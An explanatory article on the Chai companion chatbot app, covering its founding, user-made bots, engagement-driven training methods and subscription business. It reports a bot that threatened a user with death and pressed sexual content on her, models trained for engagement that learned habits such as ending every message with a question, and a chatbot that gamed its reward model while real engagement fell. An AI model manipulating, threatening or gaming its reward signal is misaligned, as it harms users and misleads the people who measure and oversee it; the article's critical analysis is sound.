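# The Chai companion app: its design, user-made bots and engagement business model

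## What is Chai, and how do its user-made bots work?

Chai is a phone app for text conversations with chatbot characters. Users make most of these characters, including therapists, teachers, playground bullies and boyfriends. Chai is a companion app, meaning its chatbots are meant for ongoing personal or fictional relationships rather than tasks such as drafting a letter. Chai Research, a company of about 15 people in Palo Alto, California, runs the app, and by early 2025 about 1.4 million people were using it on a given day.

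### The company

William Beauchamp, the founder and chief executive, came to chatbots from finance. He told the story in early 2025 on Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, in the episode *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chai AI with >1.4m DAU*. He studied economics at Cambridge, put about $100,000 of poker winnings into trading on his own account, and built a firm of mathematicians and physicists whose algorithms, he says, earned around £5 million a year. At 30 he decided that the firm would do little beyond making its staff rich. He considered cryptocurrency but thought success there would end in trouble. He wanted something governments wouldn't have a problem with and settled on chatbots, though regulators have since taken issue with them.

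Sources disagree about when Chai began, partly because they are dating different things. In a July 2026 press release, CHAI AI (2026), as the company now calls itself, says that Beauchamp started work with his sister in Cambridge in 2020 and that people have used the platform for "over 5 years", which would mean since before mid-July 2021. Product Hunt, a site where developers announce new software, gives a launch date of 21 August 2021 on its page *Chai* (2021). But *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework*, by company researchers Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023), puts the "inception of the deployed platform" at 5 May 2022. That can't be the first public release if the app was already on Product Hunt in August 2021. The later date may mark a rebuilt version, but the paper doesn't explain it. The rest of the evidence fits a prototype in 2020 and a public app in 2021.

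The company left Cambridge for Palo Alto in 2022. In an April 2026 release from CHAI AI (2026), Beauchamp gives the reason as engineers: California was where he could find good ones. On the podcast he also talked about money. He had put in about £2 million himself and was the only investor when Character.AI, a rival with a very similar product, began raising sums in the hundreds of millions and serving much larger models. Chai's users noticed and complained. (Character.AI has since gone bankrupt, as Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, reported in October.)

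### Models, bots and a few measurements

A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. Given the beginning of a passage, it picks a likely next word or piece of a word, adds it, and repeats until it has a whole reply. Beauchamp compares the way it works out what should happen next in a conversation to the way a video game's physics engine works out what should happen when a car is dropped on a bridge.

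A bot on Chai is a name, a picture and a written description, which together define a character for a model to play. One model can play any number of bots, and replacing it can change how they behave. The Canadian novelist Sheila Heti made a bot named Alice on Chai in the summer of 2022. By the following spring she no longer recognised it, she recounts in The Yale Review's *Chasing Alice*, although it was nominally the same character. When she asked Alice in February 2023 how it was born, it told a story about an egg that fell out of "mommy's butt". In January 2025 it answered the same question with a paragraph on "advanced algorithms and neural networks". The company had been replacing the underlying model. Other users complained on Reddit and Discord that they no longer recognised their bots either.

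Chai's publications often use a few terms from the app business. *Engagement* is how much people use the app, which Chai measures by conversation length or time spent. *Daily active users* are the people who use it on a given day. *Retention* is the share of new users who are active on a given day after joining. If 1,000 people install the app on 1 March and 200 of them use it on 31 March, day-30 retention is 20%.

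An *A/B test* is an experiment that gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions of the app and compares what they do. Chai's attempt at spoken replies shows how much authority the company gives to these tests. The team spent three months building the feature, and Beauchamp expected a hit. The test found no change in any of the numbers. He assumed a bug, and the team spent a week looking for one. There wasn't one: only 10 to 15% of users ever pressed the button, and those who did used it 10 to 15% of the time, so the feature touched about 2% of the experience. Chai took it out. (Voices seem to have come back since, because the App Store's *CHAI* listing advertised them in May 2026.)

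### Making a bot

Making a bot takes no programming and little time; Heti made Alice in "no more than a minute or two." The form for creating bots has changed over the years, but its main parts have stayed the same.

The maker first picks a name and uploads a picture. Heti named her bot Alice and used a picture of a blonde model from a clothing website. The maker then writes the opening message, which the bot sends at the start of every conversation. Alice's was "What do you think reality is?" Next, the maker describes the bot's personality. In a 2023 version described by Lu and colleagues, users chose keywords such as *bubbly* or *intelligent*. A year earlier, Heti adjusted some parameters, answered questions about Alice's characteristics and added a short status message about liking philosophical conversations. Finally, the maker writes a backstory, which can be anything from a sentence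 to a thousand words.

Take an invented bot named Ines. The picture shows a woman in oilskins. Her maker describes her as dry, stubborn and secretly glad of company, and adds that she keeps a lighthouse and ran away from a music conservatory at nineteen. Her opening message is "You're the first boat since October. Can you cook?" A user replies that he can manage soup. The app now joins all this into one piece of text, the prompt, and hands it to the model. In a simple layout it might read:

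> Ines keeps the lighthouse on a small northern island. She is dry, stubborn and secretly glad of company. At nineteen she ran away from a conservatory, and she dislikes talking about it. A visitor has just landed. Ines asked him, "You're the first boat since October. Can you cook?" He said that he could manage soup. Ines answers:

The model continues the passage. In most stories that begin this way, a woman like Ines would be rude about the soup and then hand the man a knife and some onions, so the model is likely to write something similar. If the description said "flirtatious" instead of "stubborn", the same remark about soup would lead to a different reply, without anyone having programmed a rule for either case. For the next turn, the app adds Ines's reply and the user's new message to the end of the text and sends it all to the model again. A model can read only a limited amount of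 text at once, so the oldest parts of a long conversation eventually drop out unless the app stores them and adds them back.

This explains some of the odd things that happened to Heti. Later that summer Alice, who was blonde in her picture, said she was Black, presumably because the picture never reached the model. And after at least ten conversations in a month, Alice's side of the chat included the line "But I haven't spoken to you yet!", probably because the earlier conversations weren't in the text the model received.

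Few makers write close to a thousand words, and Beauchamp doesn't want them to have to. He gives the example of a science-fiction bot. A devoted maker will describe every member of a spaceship's crew, but he would like it to be enough to ask for three crewmates, drama and some fighting. A short description is convenient for the maker, and it also leaves the model to supply most of the character. The less Ines's maker writes, the more of Ines comes from habits the company has trained into the model.

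A finished bot goes through an automatic safety check, according to Lu and colleagues, and can then stay private or go public. Other users find public bots by searching or by swiping through a feed, as they would with short videos. The company can also promote a bot. It promoted Alice, and by January 2023 she had had 5,672 conversations, according to The Yale Herald's *Hello, Sheila!* (2023). Makers can read some of the conversations with their bots if the user has opted in.

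In 2022 Heti got access to the bot-making tools as a paying member. Apple's listing now describes character creation as open to everyone. Chai Research's *Frequently Asked Questions* page credits users with creating all the bots on the platform. That was not true in 2022, when the developers had made the default bot, Eliza.

### How users came to make the bots

The first version of Chai was for programmers. Anyone could write a short Python script that took in text and returned text, and Chai would host it as a bot. Beauchamp's first bot fetched popular news from Reddit and chatted about it. He also made a recipe bot that would suggest an omelette to someone with eggs in the fridge. Nobody wanted either one. Night after night he added more, including jokes, pub quizzes and fun facts. The programmers he knew thought chatbots were lame and declined to help.

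Then Beauchamp's sister, who was finishing college and wanted to learn Python, built a therapist bot. The next day he saw that the app had 20 active users, who had spent an average of 20 minutes on it, and found they had been talking to the therapist bot.

Twenty people is a tiny sample, but it was persuasive compared with zero. Beauchamp reasoned that news and recipes were already easy to get elsewhere, but a chatbot was far better than the alternatives at answering at once, at 3am, without judging anyone. He also noticed that people loved getting compliments from it. So he tried making more humanlike bots but guessed wrong again, and his Kanye West and influencer bots flopped.

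He then stopped guessing which bots people wanted and let users make their own. Chai used GPT-J, a free language model that was small even then, and let anyone write a bot's prompt and choose its image and name. He was surprised that users made bullies, because many people enjoy a fight, and "romantic archetypes that I didn't know existed".

This is a founder's account, told years later to friendly hosts, and it is neat, as such stories tend to be, but its outline holds up. The Product Hunt page from August 2021 lists an app for users and a Python package for people who want to build bots. A year later Heti was making Alice without writing any code, so the change from the programmers' version came sometime in between.

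Beauchamp's favourite comparison for Chai is YouTube. Making a television show once meant persuading a studio to pay for it, but anyone can post a video on YouTube, and the algorithm will show it to more people if viewers like it. He thinks AI should work the same way, and complains that middle-aged men in Silicon Valley currently decide what counts as funny for a chatbot. He concedes that Chai is a long way from this. Today it is an "AI engine" with a "thin layer of UGC" (user-generated content) on top. That layer is "just prompts", plus an image and a name, and he puts it at 1% of what could be done. He would like users to train the models themselves, and says the job won't be finished until some team is earning $100 million a year from content for Chai, or spending that much on it.

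The comparison is somewhat generous to Chai, because a YouTuber makes the entire video, while the maker of a Chai bot writes a few lines and the company's model writes every word the bot sends. If Ines turns cruel in the fortieth message, her maker may have had nothing to do with it.

### Romance, sex and role-play

Heti's conversations are the best-documented record of using Chai in its early days. She published them in five parts in November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT came out. In The Paris Review's *Hello, World! Part One*, she starts talking to Eliza, whose status message was "I love to listen and help" and who shared the site with characters such as "Step Mom" and "Boyfriend (Breakup)". They discuss whether the internet is literally hell. In a later conversation, Heti offers to write a story about Eliza and asks what it should say. Eliza replies that it should say how much she loves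 Heti and wants to kiss her. Heti plays along happily until her free messages run out.

Heti then paid $134.99 for unlimited access and became less interested in texting her friends. In The Paris Review's *Hello, World! Part Two*, Eliza's messages declared that Eliza was God and demanded worship, then gave detailed sexual instructions addressed to a man. Heti objected that she wasn't turned on, that she had come to talk about ideas, and that she was a woman. The instructions continued, along with a threat that she would die in two days unless she obeyed. By *Hello, World! Part Three* (2022), she had concluded that Eliza was like most bots on the site, "primarily interested in sex", and had made another bot, Alice, to get away from it, though she still felt guilty about breaking up with Eliza.

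With Alice, it was the users who pushed for sex, though the bot's description promised philosophy. They were "mainly" young men, Heti told The Yale Herald. The developers later sent her an archive of nearly four million words of Alice's conversations, from about December 2022 to February 2023, with users who had agreed to let her read them. More than half of the conversations involved sex with Alice, and many of those were violent, with the user forcing the bot after it had refused. Other users treated Alice as a friend, felt sorry for her, or made plans to help her escape from the app.

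Conversations turned sexual both because of the model's own tendencies and because users wanted them to, and Heti saw each cause at work largely without the other. It is much harder to tell how common this was across the app. The only figure of its kind in these accounts, "more than half", is a share of conversations rather than people, and it covers one bot with a fashion model's face, over about three months, among users who had opted in.

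The company describes how people use the app but gives no figures. In March 2023, Chai Research (2023) invited the public to build bots with "the personality of a best friend"; by July 2026, CHAI AI was writing about interactive novels and avid novel readers. Its FAQ page describes the main use as entertainment, which could cover nearly everything above, and says adult content may appear if a user has switched it on. The App Store listing rates the app 18+ and marks suggestive themes as frequent and sexual content as infrequent, but these content labels don't show how people spend their time on the app.

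One of the podcast's hosts asked whether Chai separates role-play users from those who come for therapy or sexual content when it ranks its models. Beauchamp replied that people's tastes are surprisingly alike and that optimising for everyone at once works very well. He mentioned users with depression or eating disorders who credit the app with helping them, but didn't say how many.

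## How does Chai train its models to keep people talking?

Chai trains its models on what users do after they read a reply. The company described the method in March 2023 in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), which Beauchamp co-wrote. The paper proposed "social chatbots that prioritize user engagement to enhance retention". The researchers assume, reasonably enough, that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and come back more often. They then reason in reverse, treating long conversations and returning users as signs that the chatbot is good.

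### The 2023 method

Chai's researchers started with GPT-J, the free model behind the early user-made bots. Developers usually fine-tune a general model, which means training it further on the kind of text they want it to write. The researchers found that fine-tuning on ordinary conversations made the model bland, and that novels and other literature worked better.

Next, Chai needed a way to tell captivating replies from dull ones. OpenAI had shown that a company could pay people to rank a model's replies, then train a second model to predict the rankings. But ranking tens of thousands of replies by hand is slow and expensive, and contractors aren't necessarily good judges of what users will enjoy. Chai instead took its labels from its users' behaviour, using 50 million partial conversations from the app.

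Under the main label, a reply counts as engaging if the user sends at least K more messages after it. Suppose someone talks to Ines, the lighthouse keeper, and stops after her sixth reply. With K = 2, her first four replies are labeled 1, because at least two messages followed each of them, and her fifth and sixth are labeled 0. This is crude, since the user may have stopped for an unrelated reason, such as a bus arriving. But such interruptions are as likely after good replies as after bad ones, so their effects should mostly cancel out over millions of conversations. The researchers tried values of K from 1 to 8 and found no benefit in going above 2.

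Two other labels came from buttons in the app. Users can regenerate a reply they don't like, so a reply got a 0 if the user regenerated it and a 1 otherwise. The app also asks users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars.

The team used these labels to train a reward model, a second and much smaller model that scores replies. It reads the recent conversation and a candidate reply *r*, and estimates the probability, R(*r*), that the reply would earn a 1. When a user sends a message, the chat model writes N different replies, which it can do because it chooses its words partly at random. The app shows the user only the one with the highest score:

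> reply shown = argmax R(*r*), for *r* in {*r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₙ}

"Argmax" just means "whichever candidate makes R largest", and the whole procedure is called best-of-N selection. Say Ines's visitor has written that he ought to be getting back to his boat. With N = 4, the candidates and their scores (as invented as Ines) might be:

| Candidate reply | R(*r*) |
|---|---|
| "Go, then." | 0.22 |
| "Mind the third step. It's loose." | 0.41 |
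| "Tide's against you until morning." | 0.63 |
| "Before you go, who told you I was here?" | 0.78 |

The app sends the fourth reply. The visitor never sees the second, which is arguably the best written and the most likely to come from a real lighthouse keeper.

### Longer conversations and returning users

To test a reward model quickly, Irvine and colleagues ran an A/B test and compared mean conversation length (MCL) over at least 12 hours. This is the average number of messages that a user sends in a session:

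> MCL = (|C₁| + |C₂| + … + |Cₘ|) / m

Here m is the number of sessions and |C| is the number of user messages in one of them. Three sessions of 4, 10 and 40 messages give a mean of 18, mostly because of the long session. Similarly, the mean across an app may rise because a few people talk much more, or because many talk a little more.

Adding training data lengthened conversations the most. As the team went from 62,000 labelled replies to 24 million, each tenfold increase added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length. Making the reward model ten times larger added only about 5 points. With the full 24 million replies, conversations were about 50% longer than with no reward model. Generating eight candidate replies instead of four lengthened conversations by 6.9% but took twice the computation. An extra second of delay shortened conversations by 3%, and two seconds shortened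 them by 6.1%. The team stayed with four candidates.

Star ratings, the only label in which users gave an opinion, were much less useful for lengthening conversations than labels based on what users did. The best reward model trained on the ratings lengthened conversations by just under 10%, possibly in part because 84% of the ratings were four stars, which left little to learn from.

In a 30-day test, the researchers gave separate groups of new users one of three reward models, or none. One predicted whether the user would keep talking, another whether the user would leave the reply alone rather than regenerate it, and the third whether the user would do both.

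| What the reward model predicted | Change in mean conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative gains over the group with no reward model. If 100 out of 1,000 people in that group were still active on day 30, a 30.3% gain would mean about 130 out of 1,000.

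The label that lengthened conversations most improved retention least. Each retention figure has a margin of about ±4.5 percentage points, so the combined label's lead over the regeneration label could be chance, but the gap between 12.1% and 24.7% is less likely to be. Irvine and colleagues had suspected that regenerations carried separate information about retention, though they don't say what it might be. One possibility is that an irritating reply can also keep a conversation going. If Ines forgets about the soup, her visitor will write back to correct her, and her mistake will count as a success under the first label. Pressing the regenerate button is a much clearer sign that a user disliked the reply. That can't be the whole explanation, because users regenerated about 8% fewer replies in all three groups.

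This result casts doubt on how the team chose which models to test. Normally, a reward model got a 30-day trial only if it had beaten the previous best on conversation length. The regeneration model would probably have failed that test, yet it kept about twice as many extra users as the model that won on length.

### Blending

Chai's next published idea was simpler. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Blending Is All You Need*, asked whether several small models could take turns and do the work of one big one. Their algorithm fits in four steps:

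1. The user sends a message.
2. The app picks one of N models at random, each with probability 1/N.
3. That model reads the conversation so far and writes the reply.
4. The app waits for the next message and goes back to step 1.

The user sees a single character throughout. Each model receives the other models' replies as if they were its own earlier lines, so if one model writes that the character burned the soup, the next continues from there. Beauchamp told Latent Space that if one model is smart and another is funny, sending half the messages to each gives the user a bot that is both.

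Lu and colleagues blended two models of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) with one of 13 billion. Over 30 days, they compared the blend with each of its three models and with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which they put at 175 billion parameters. They measured engagement by time spent. On its own, each smaller model did worse than GPT-3.5, but the blend beat it on both engagement and retention, with about a twentieth of the computation.

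The write-up is careless in places. The main text and a caption give different figures for the size of each group (at least 10,000 users and 5,000) and for the day of the headline comparison (day 20 and day 30). The comparison may also have been uneven. Chai had fine-tuned its three small models on conversations and given them best-of-N selection with a reward model, but the paper describes no such help for GPT-3.5. So the test doesn't show that three small models beat a large one when all get the same treatment. It does suggest that blending adds something, because the three models had the same advantages on their own and still lost.

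Lu and colleagues think the approach works because of variety, and because each model picks up some of the others' strengths by reading their replies. That sounds right, but their test measured how long people stayed and whether they came back, which doesn't show why the approach works.

### Chaiverse

Chai gets many of the models it blends from outside developers, through Chaiverse, a platform it launched in April 2023. Tom Lu (2024) reports in *Crowdsourcing the leap to Ten Trillion-Parameter AGI* that these developers had submitted 1,211 models by January 2024. He also reports that Chai's own models had beaten GPT-3.5 by 20% on day-30 engagement, and that a combination of the best Chaiverse models beat Chai's own by another 40%. Together, these give the 68% gain over GPT-3.5 that he advertises (1.2 × 1.4 = 1.68).

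Chai Research's *Chai Prize* describes an early version of the process. A developer fine-tuned a model, uploaded it to a public site and submitted it with one command. Chai checked the model, loaded it onto its own machines and offered it to users who had chosen a beta mode and agreed to share their conversations. These users chose whether to give it a thumbs-up and could add a written comment. Chai wanted the first feedback to reach the developer within about five minutes.

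Chai later switched to comparisons, in which the app shows a user two replies from different models and the user picks the better one. Chai turns these choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which beating a strong opponent earns more points than beating a weak one. Beauchamp says about 5,000 replies are enough to rank a model accurately, and that the bottom 80% of submissions "totally suck". Chai Research's *Chaiverse* explains that outside developers can also submit blends of models, as well as reward models, which judge the replies.

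Paired choices appealed to Chai mainly because they were fast. A test of day-30 retention takes a month, but Beauchamp says paired choices gave the company an answer in about three hours. It went from trying perhaps three models a week to at least 100.

The three-hour test shows which reply people prefer when they read it, whereas a retention test shows whether they come back. The two may usually agree, but in the 2023 results a quick measure and a slow one ranked the reward models differently. Beauchamp's evidence that the new system worked is mostly that the app improved quickly once the system was running, and that from around October 2024 users began saying Chai was better than Character.AI. He also credits advertising and Character.AI's troubles for Chai's growth that year, so growth alone doesn't show that the system worked.

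Tom Lu had hoped to replace the random choice of model in blending with a "controller", which would work like a video site's recommendations. It would score each model on qualities such as being descriptive, fun or factual, then pick the one that seemed to suit the conversation best. To train it, he considered using regenerations, star ratings and conversation length, the same signals as in 2023. A year later Beauchamp told Latent Space that he preferred random choice, because matching a model to each message had turned out to be expensive and not much better.

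### Newer methods and learned habits

By early 2025 Chai was generating 16 candidates for each reply, up from four in the 2023 tests. The reward model can only score a complete reply, so Chai shows each reply all at once, while many chatbots show theirs word by word. Beauchamp described a simple reward model in nearly the same terms as the 2023 paper. It predicts whether the user will respond, and if not, he said, "don't bother sending it".

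The company had also begun to change the chat models themselves. Chai Research's June 2025 press release, *CHAI AI* (2025), lists best-of-N alongside four training methods: DPO, SimPO, CPO and GRPO. The first three use pairs of replies, adjusting the model to make the reply people preferred more likely and the other less likely. GRPO has the model write a group of replies, scores them, and adjusts the model towards those that scored above the group's average. Unlike best-of-N, which only filters a model's replies, this training changes what the model writes. Chai says that these methods raise its Elo scores and lead to "longer Day-30 retention", but gives no figures. Its 2026 publicity is even vaguer, referring to "advanced AI techniques to increase the entertainment value of its bots".

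A model trained this way can pick up habits that nobody asked for. One of them comes up in MLST's *Blurring Reality* (2025), a podcast episode with Beauchamp and two of his engineers that Chai paid for in order to attract recruits. The conversation turns to models that, after training for engagement, start to end every message with a question. (The hosts acknowledge that some of the discussion of possible negatives "got edited out", so this part survived the edit.)

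The 2023 labels could encourage this habit, because a question invites an answer and the user's next messages turn a 0 into a 1. A reward model trained on enough conversations will tend to choose the reply in which Ines asks who told you she was here over the one in which she warns you about the step. This can happen without anyone at Chai intending it. The questions also become tiresome, and a machine-written summary of the episode, *Blurring Reality*, presents blending as Chai's remedy for repetitive questioning. The summary is unreliable (it names the founder as "Wilbo Champ"), but the idea is plausible, since fewer messages will end in a question if only one model in three has the habit. However, if models pick up one another's strengths from the conversation, they can presumably pick up this habit too.

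Beauchamp himself raised swearing as another example of the problem. He told Latent Space that he could make any language model "20% funnier" by training it to swear, because users like it when the AI swears, and he wondered whether a gain like that was a real improvement or a superficial one. His answer was to rely on more human feedback and make it more robust. That would help with noise, but if people reliably vote for swearing, more votes will only measure that preference more precisely.

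Optimizing too hard for a reward model's score can also backfire, even if engagement is the only goal. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a technical report on a social chatbot for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, describes a version whose replies the reward model rated better 70.7% of the time, while real engagement fell. The chatbot had learned to score well on the reward model rather than to engage users. The developers caught the problem because they were still measuring engagement separately, which is a good reason to keep slower tests with real users alongside the fast reward-model tests. They decided to keep the reward model's preference rate below 65% in later versions.

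### Whether users are better off

All of these safeguards check one measure of engagement against another, so none of them measures whether people are better off for using the app. Suppose two users each send Ines 60 messages at three in the morning. One is on holiday and enjoying the chat, while the other has work at eight and has been trying for a week to stop doing this. Their messages give Ines the same labels, and if both users are back on day 30, they count equally towards retention. Someone who used the app through a lonely winter, made some friends and deleted it in spring counts against retention.

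In an announcement about its models, Chai Research listed "alignment" among its measures of quality and defined it by the question "Does the AI respect the user's intent?" This sounds broader than keeping people talking, but it concerns whether the bot does what the user wants in the conversation, and even a user who should stop because of work at eight does, in some sense, want to continue.

The best defence of Chai's approach is that people can leave. Beauchamp argues that switching apps is easy, that "you can't cheat consumers", and that they stay only where the experience is better. This is somewhat persuasive, and it is a reason to trust retention more than conversation length. A researcher on a podcast from Northwestern University's Ryan Institute on Complexity argues that AI should be judged by how well it improves people's lives, not by short-term engagement. Thirty-day retention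 isn't an especially short-term measure, but people do go back for years to things they wish they used less.

Beauchamp contrasts chatting with an AI with using TikTok, where he describes swiping through videos, getting lazier and lazier, and then realising that he has wasted 40 minutes. He thinks people don't feel remorse after chatting with an AI because they take part in it. He may be right, but TikTok does very well on time spent and on getting people to come back, so these measures can't show that Chai is different. The company would have to ask its users how they feel afterwards to find out. In 2023 it randomly assigned groups of thousands of people and followed them for a month, but the published results contain no such question.

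## How does Chai make money from long conversations?

Chai sells subscriptions and shows adverts to people who don't subscribe. Longer conversations help with both but also raise Chai's computing costs.

### Prices and tiers

There are two paid tiers, Premium and Ultra. These were the main US prices on Apple's App Store in May 2026:

| Tier | Monthly | Yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Premium | $13.99 | $134.99 |
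| Ultra | $29.99 | $269.99 |

Yearly Premium also appears there at $94.99, $174.99 and $214.99. These could be old prices or prices Chai is testing on different groups of users. Sheila Heti paid $134.99 in 2022, so the standard yearly price has apparently not changed in four years.

Prices differ by country. Premium costs ₦6,300 a month in the Nigerian App Store, well below the American price. The German App Store also lists weekly plans, at €6.99 or €8.99 for Premium and €22.99 for Ultra. Renewing weekly Ultra for a year would cost about €1,195, compared with €299.99 for the yearly plan.

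It's harder to say what the money buys. According to Chai Research's FAQ page, from about early 2024, free users got 70 messages every three hours and saw adverts, and a subscription removed both the limit and the adverts. Chai seems to have dropped the limit since then. In a review on the US App Store listing, *Build and Share AI*, as it stood in April 2026, one user remembers when Chai limited messages and complains that bots have almost no memory unless you pay for it. Another reviewer had put up with an advert on opening each chat and was now getting them in the middle. Chai doesn't explain in the listing what Ultra adds to Premium.

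### Why long conversations pay, and what they cost

Beauchamp told Latent Space that a typical session on Chai lasts 90 minutes, compared with 70 on TikTok, and that users send about 150 messages in that time. At that pace, a free user would have reached the old limit after 42 minutes, probably in the middle of a scene. Someone who gets bored after 20 messages never reaches the limit and has no reason to pay to remove it, so a model that keeps people talking also creates customers for unlimited messages. Longer chats raise advertising revenue more directly, by leaving room for more adverts.

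But every reply costs money to generate, and a subscriber pays the same $13.99 a month whether they send ten messages or ten thousand. In the short run, Chai profits most from subscribers who rarely use the app, but they tend to cancel. Chai needs subscribers who are attached enough to renew, and those subscribers send a lot of messages.

Better replies also cost more. Beauchamp says you can always improve the experience by using a bigger model, letting it remember more of the conversation, or generating more candidate replies, all of which take more computing. He therefore cares about performance per dollar rather than performance alone. Best-of-N selection and blending appeal to Chai partly because they get better conversations out of fairly small models. Chai also switched to faster software from a company called MK1 to run its models.

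### Four cents a day

Latent Space published the interview on 26 January 2025. The hosts put Chai's revenue at over $22 million and its daily active users at 1.4 million, and Beauchamp didn't correct them. That works out as:

> $22 million / 1.4 million = about $16 per daily user per year
>
> $16 / 365 = about 4 cents per daily user per day

If each daily user sends 150 messages, Chai earns about 29 cents for every thousand replies it shows. But it generates several candidates for each reply and shows only one. With four candidates, as in the 2023 tests, Chai generates 600 replies for those 150 messages. With the 16 that Beauchamp described in the interview, it generates 2,400 and earns less than two cents per thousand generated.

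I would not lean on the 150, though, and neither, perhaps, would Beauchamp, who introduced it with "say".

 

In its FAQ, the company reported about a billion messages a month and 600,000 to 800,000 daily users for early 2024. That is roughly 40 to 55 messages per daily user per day, or fewer if the billion includes the bots' replies, so the figure of 150 probably describes an enthusiastic user. At 50 messages a day, Chai would still earn only about 86 cents per thousand replies shown.

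Two of Chai's main costs are computing and winning new users. In the interview, a host said that Chai had spent $10 million on computing in 2024 and would probably triple that, and Beauchamp agreed. Beauchamp also said that Chai was spending $40,000 a day on winning new users. Apple takes a share too, with a standard commission of 30% of subscription fees in a subscriber's first year and 15% after that, according to iClarified's *Apple Set to Top $1 Billion From AI Apps* (2026).

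| | Per year | Per daily user per day |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $22 million | 4.3 cents |
| Computing, 2024 | $10 million | 2.0 cents |
| Winning users, at the January 2025 rate | $14.6 million | 2.9 cents |
| Apple's share, if all revenue were first-year subscriptions | $6.6 million | 1.3 cents |

Even without salaries, the costs exceed the revenue. Chai may not have lost money in 2024, because it had only just started buying adverts on this scale. The Apple figure is also a worst case, since some revenue comes from advertising and some subscribers have stayed for more than a year. But at January's rate of spending, with its computing bill about to triple, Chai had to grow quickly or find investors.

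Chai doesn't publish how much of its revenue comes from subscriptions and how much from adverts. If all $22 million had come from yearly Premium plans at the US price, about 163,000 people would have been paying, or one daily user in nine. Chai keeps about $94 of a $134.99 plan in the first year and $115 in the second, because Apple takes a lower commission on renewals.

### Winning users

By late 2024 Chai had reached a million daily users, without advertising, according to Beauchamp. He then hired a former head of growth from ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Chai first spent $20,000 a day on acquiring users and soon doubled that. Beauchamp estimated that this was still half of what Character.AI or another rival, Talkie, might be spending, and that because of it Chai went from about doubling each year to tripling.

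Many other users find Chai by browsing the app stores. Beauchamp says the stores rank apps by retention, user spending and star ratings, and that an app in the top 50 for entertainment gets a steady supply of new users for free. In 2024, Chai outgrew its Google database at around 500,000 daily users and spent about three months moving parts of the system elsewhere. New users opened a broken app and left, and Chai fell in the rankings. Beauchamp says an app can take a long time to climb back unless it pays for adverts and jumps to the top.

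Chai benefits from retention in more than one way. Users who stay may subscribe, and in the meantime they raise the app's ranking, which helps new people find it. Chai then trains its models on the new users' behaviour as well.

Chai aims its advertising at people likely to use the app heavily, in addition to training its models to encourage heavy use. In a February 2026 release, Chai AI (2026) says it directs its spending at "high-value, highly engaged users" and expects to earn back the cost of winning a customer in under a year. Such targeting is ordinary practice for an app business.

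### From $20 million to $100 million

Chai's revenue has since grown about fivefold, if its press releases are right:

| Date | Annualised revenue | Announced by |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | $20 million | Chai AI, February 2026 |
| November 2025 | $48 million | Chai AI, November 2025 |
| End of 2025 | $58 million | Chai AI, February 2026 |
| End of March 2026 | over $80 million | CHAI AI, April 2026 |
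| July 2026 | over $100 million | CHAI AI, July 2026 |

The company itself reported the November figure (Chai AI, 2025) and the April and July figures (both CHAI AI), as well as its user counts, session lengths and advertising budget.

Annualised revenue usually means the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so Chai didn't necessarily take in $58 million during 2025. If revenue rose fairly steadily from a rate of $20 million to one of $58 million, the year's total was about $35 million to $40 million. If computing costs were triple their 2024 level, they would have been $30 million, and advertising at $40,000 a day would have added $14.6 million. On those assumptions Chai spent more than it earned in 2025, which would explain why it needed outside money. Two of its investors are in the computing business, where much of Chai's spending goes. AMD makes chips, and CoreWeave rents out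 computing power.

Another revenue figure in circulation, $120 million, seems to come from a Reuters newsletter of 14 October 2026, *The rise and fall of an AI chatbot darling*. It fits the trend but may be a later number from the company.

The valuations are weaker evidence. A $450 million valuation dated to January 2024 is unconfirmed. The April 2026 release gives a figure of $2.4 billion, which is the subject of "talks" in the headline and an "estimated" valuation in the text, but it doesn't name who made the estimate. That valuation would be 30 times Chai's annualised revenue at the time.

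Little outside evidence is available to check these claims. AppGoblin, which tracks App Store listings, put Chai at about 200,000 iPhone installs a month in May 2026, with a steady trend. If installs were flat while revenue rose by a quarter in a few months, Chai was probably earning more per user, though growth on Android could also explain the increase.

### Cutting back free use

In January 2026, Chai tried to earn more from its users by sorting countries into tiers. People in "high tier" countries could still chat for free with adverts, while those in "low tier" countries had to subscribe. Beauchamp blamed rising computing bills. A reply costs about the same to generate wherever the user lives, but advertisers pay much less to reach people in some countries, so free users there can easily cost more than they bring in.

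Users complained that Chai had explained the change badly and that the list of countries was inconsistent. Chai then announced a "basic" tier with unlimited messages and adverts meant to cover electricity and infrastructure. By March, when Australia's online safety regulator published findings on Chai, users in Australia needed a subscription to chat.

In February, Chai introduced token limits without announcing them. A token is a word or piece of a word, so these limits restrict how much text the models process, not just how many messages a user sends. They froze conversations for both free and paying users, and some subscribers reported being locked out for several hours to a week. Many of them had paid so that they wouldn't run out. Two months later, Chai still advertised chats with "no limitations on the length or frequency" in its US listing. The German listing from June lacks both that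 promise and the words "all for free".

### Apple's review

On 12 July 2026 CHAI AI announced that its app was in Apple's review process. Apple reviews every new app and update, so this may have been routine, though companies rarely issue press releases about routine updates. Chai said that its whole team had worked from 9am to 9pm on a Saturday to finish a new safety system "as fast as possible", and Beauchamp called the new version the safest yet. The announcement reads as though Apple had demanded changes, but Chai gave no reason for the review and didn't say that Apple had objected to anything. The app was in the German store in June. It is unclear whether it left any of Apple's stores in July or whether it is in them now.

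Chai had disappeared before, in October 2023, when PiunikaWeb (2023) reported that it was missing from both Apple's and Google's stores. The developers emailed users to say that it would return within a week or two, and it was back on iPhones by 25 October. Talkie once vanished from Apple's US store too, for unspecified "technical reasons", according to Chen, in *Chinese-owned Character.ai rival vanishes from US App Store*. In both cases people who already had the app could keep using it. A removal mainly cuts off new users, which is serious for a company that spends heavily to attract them.

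### Character.AI's bankruptcy

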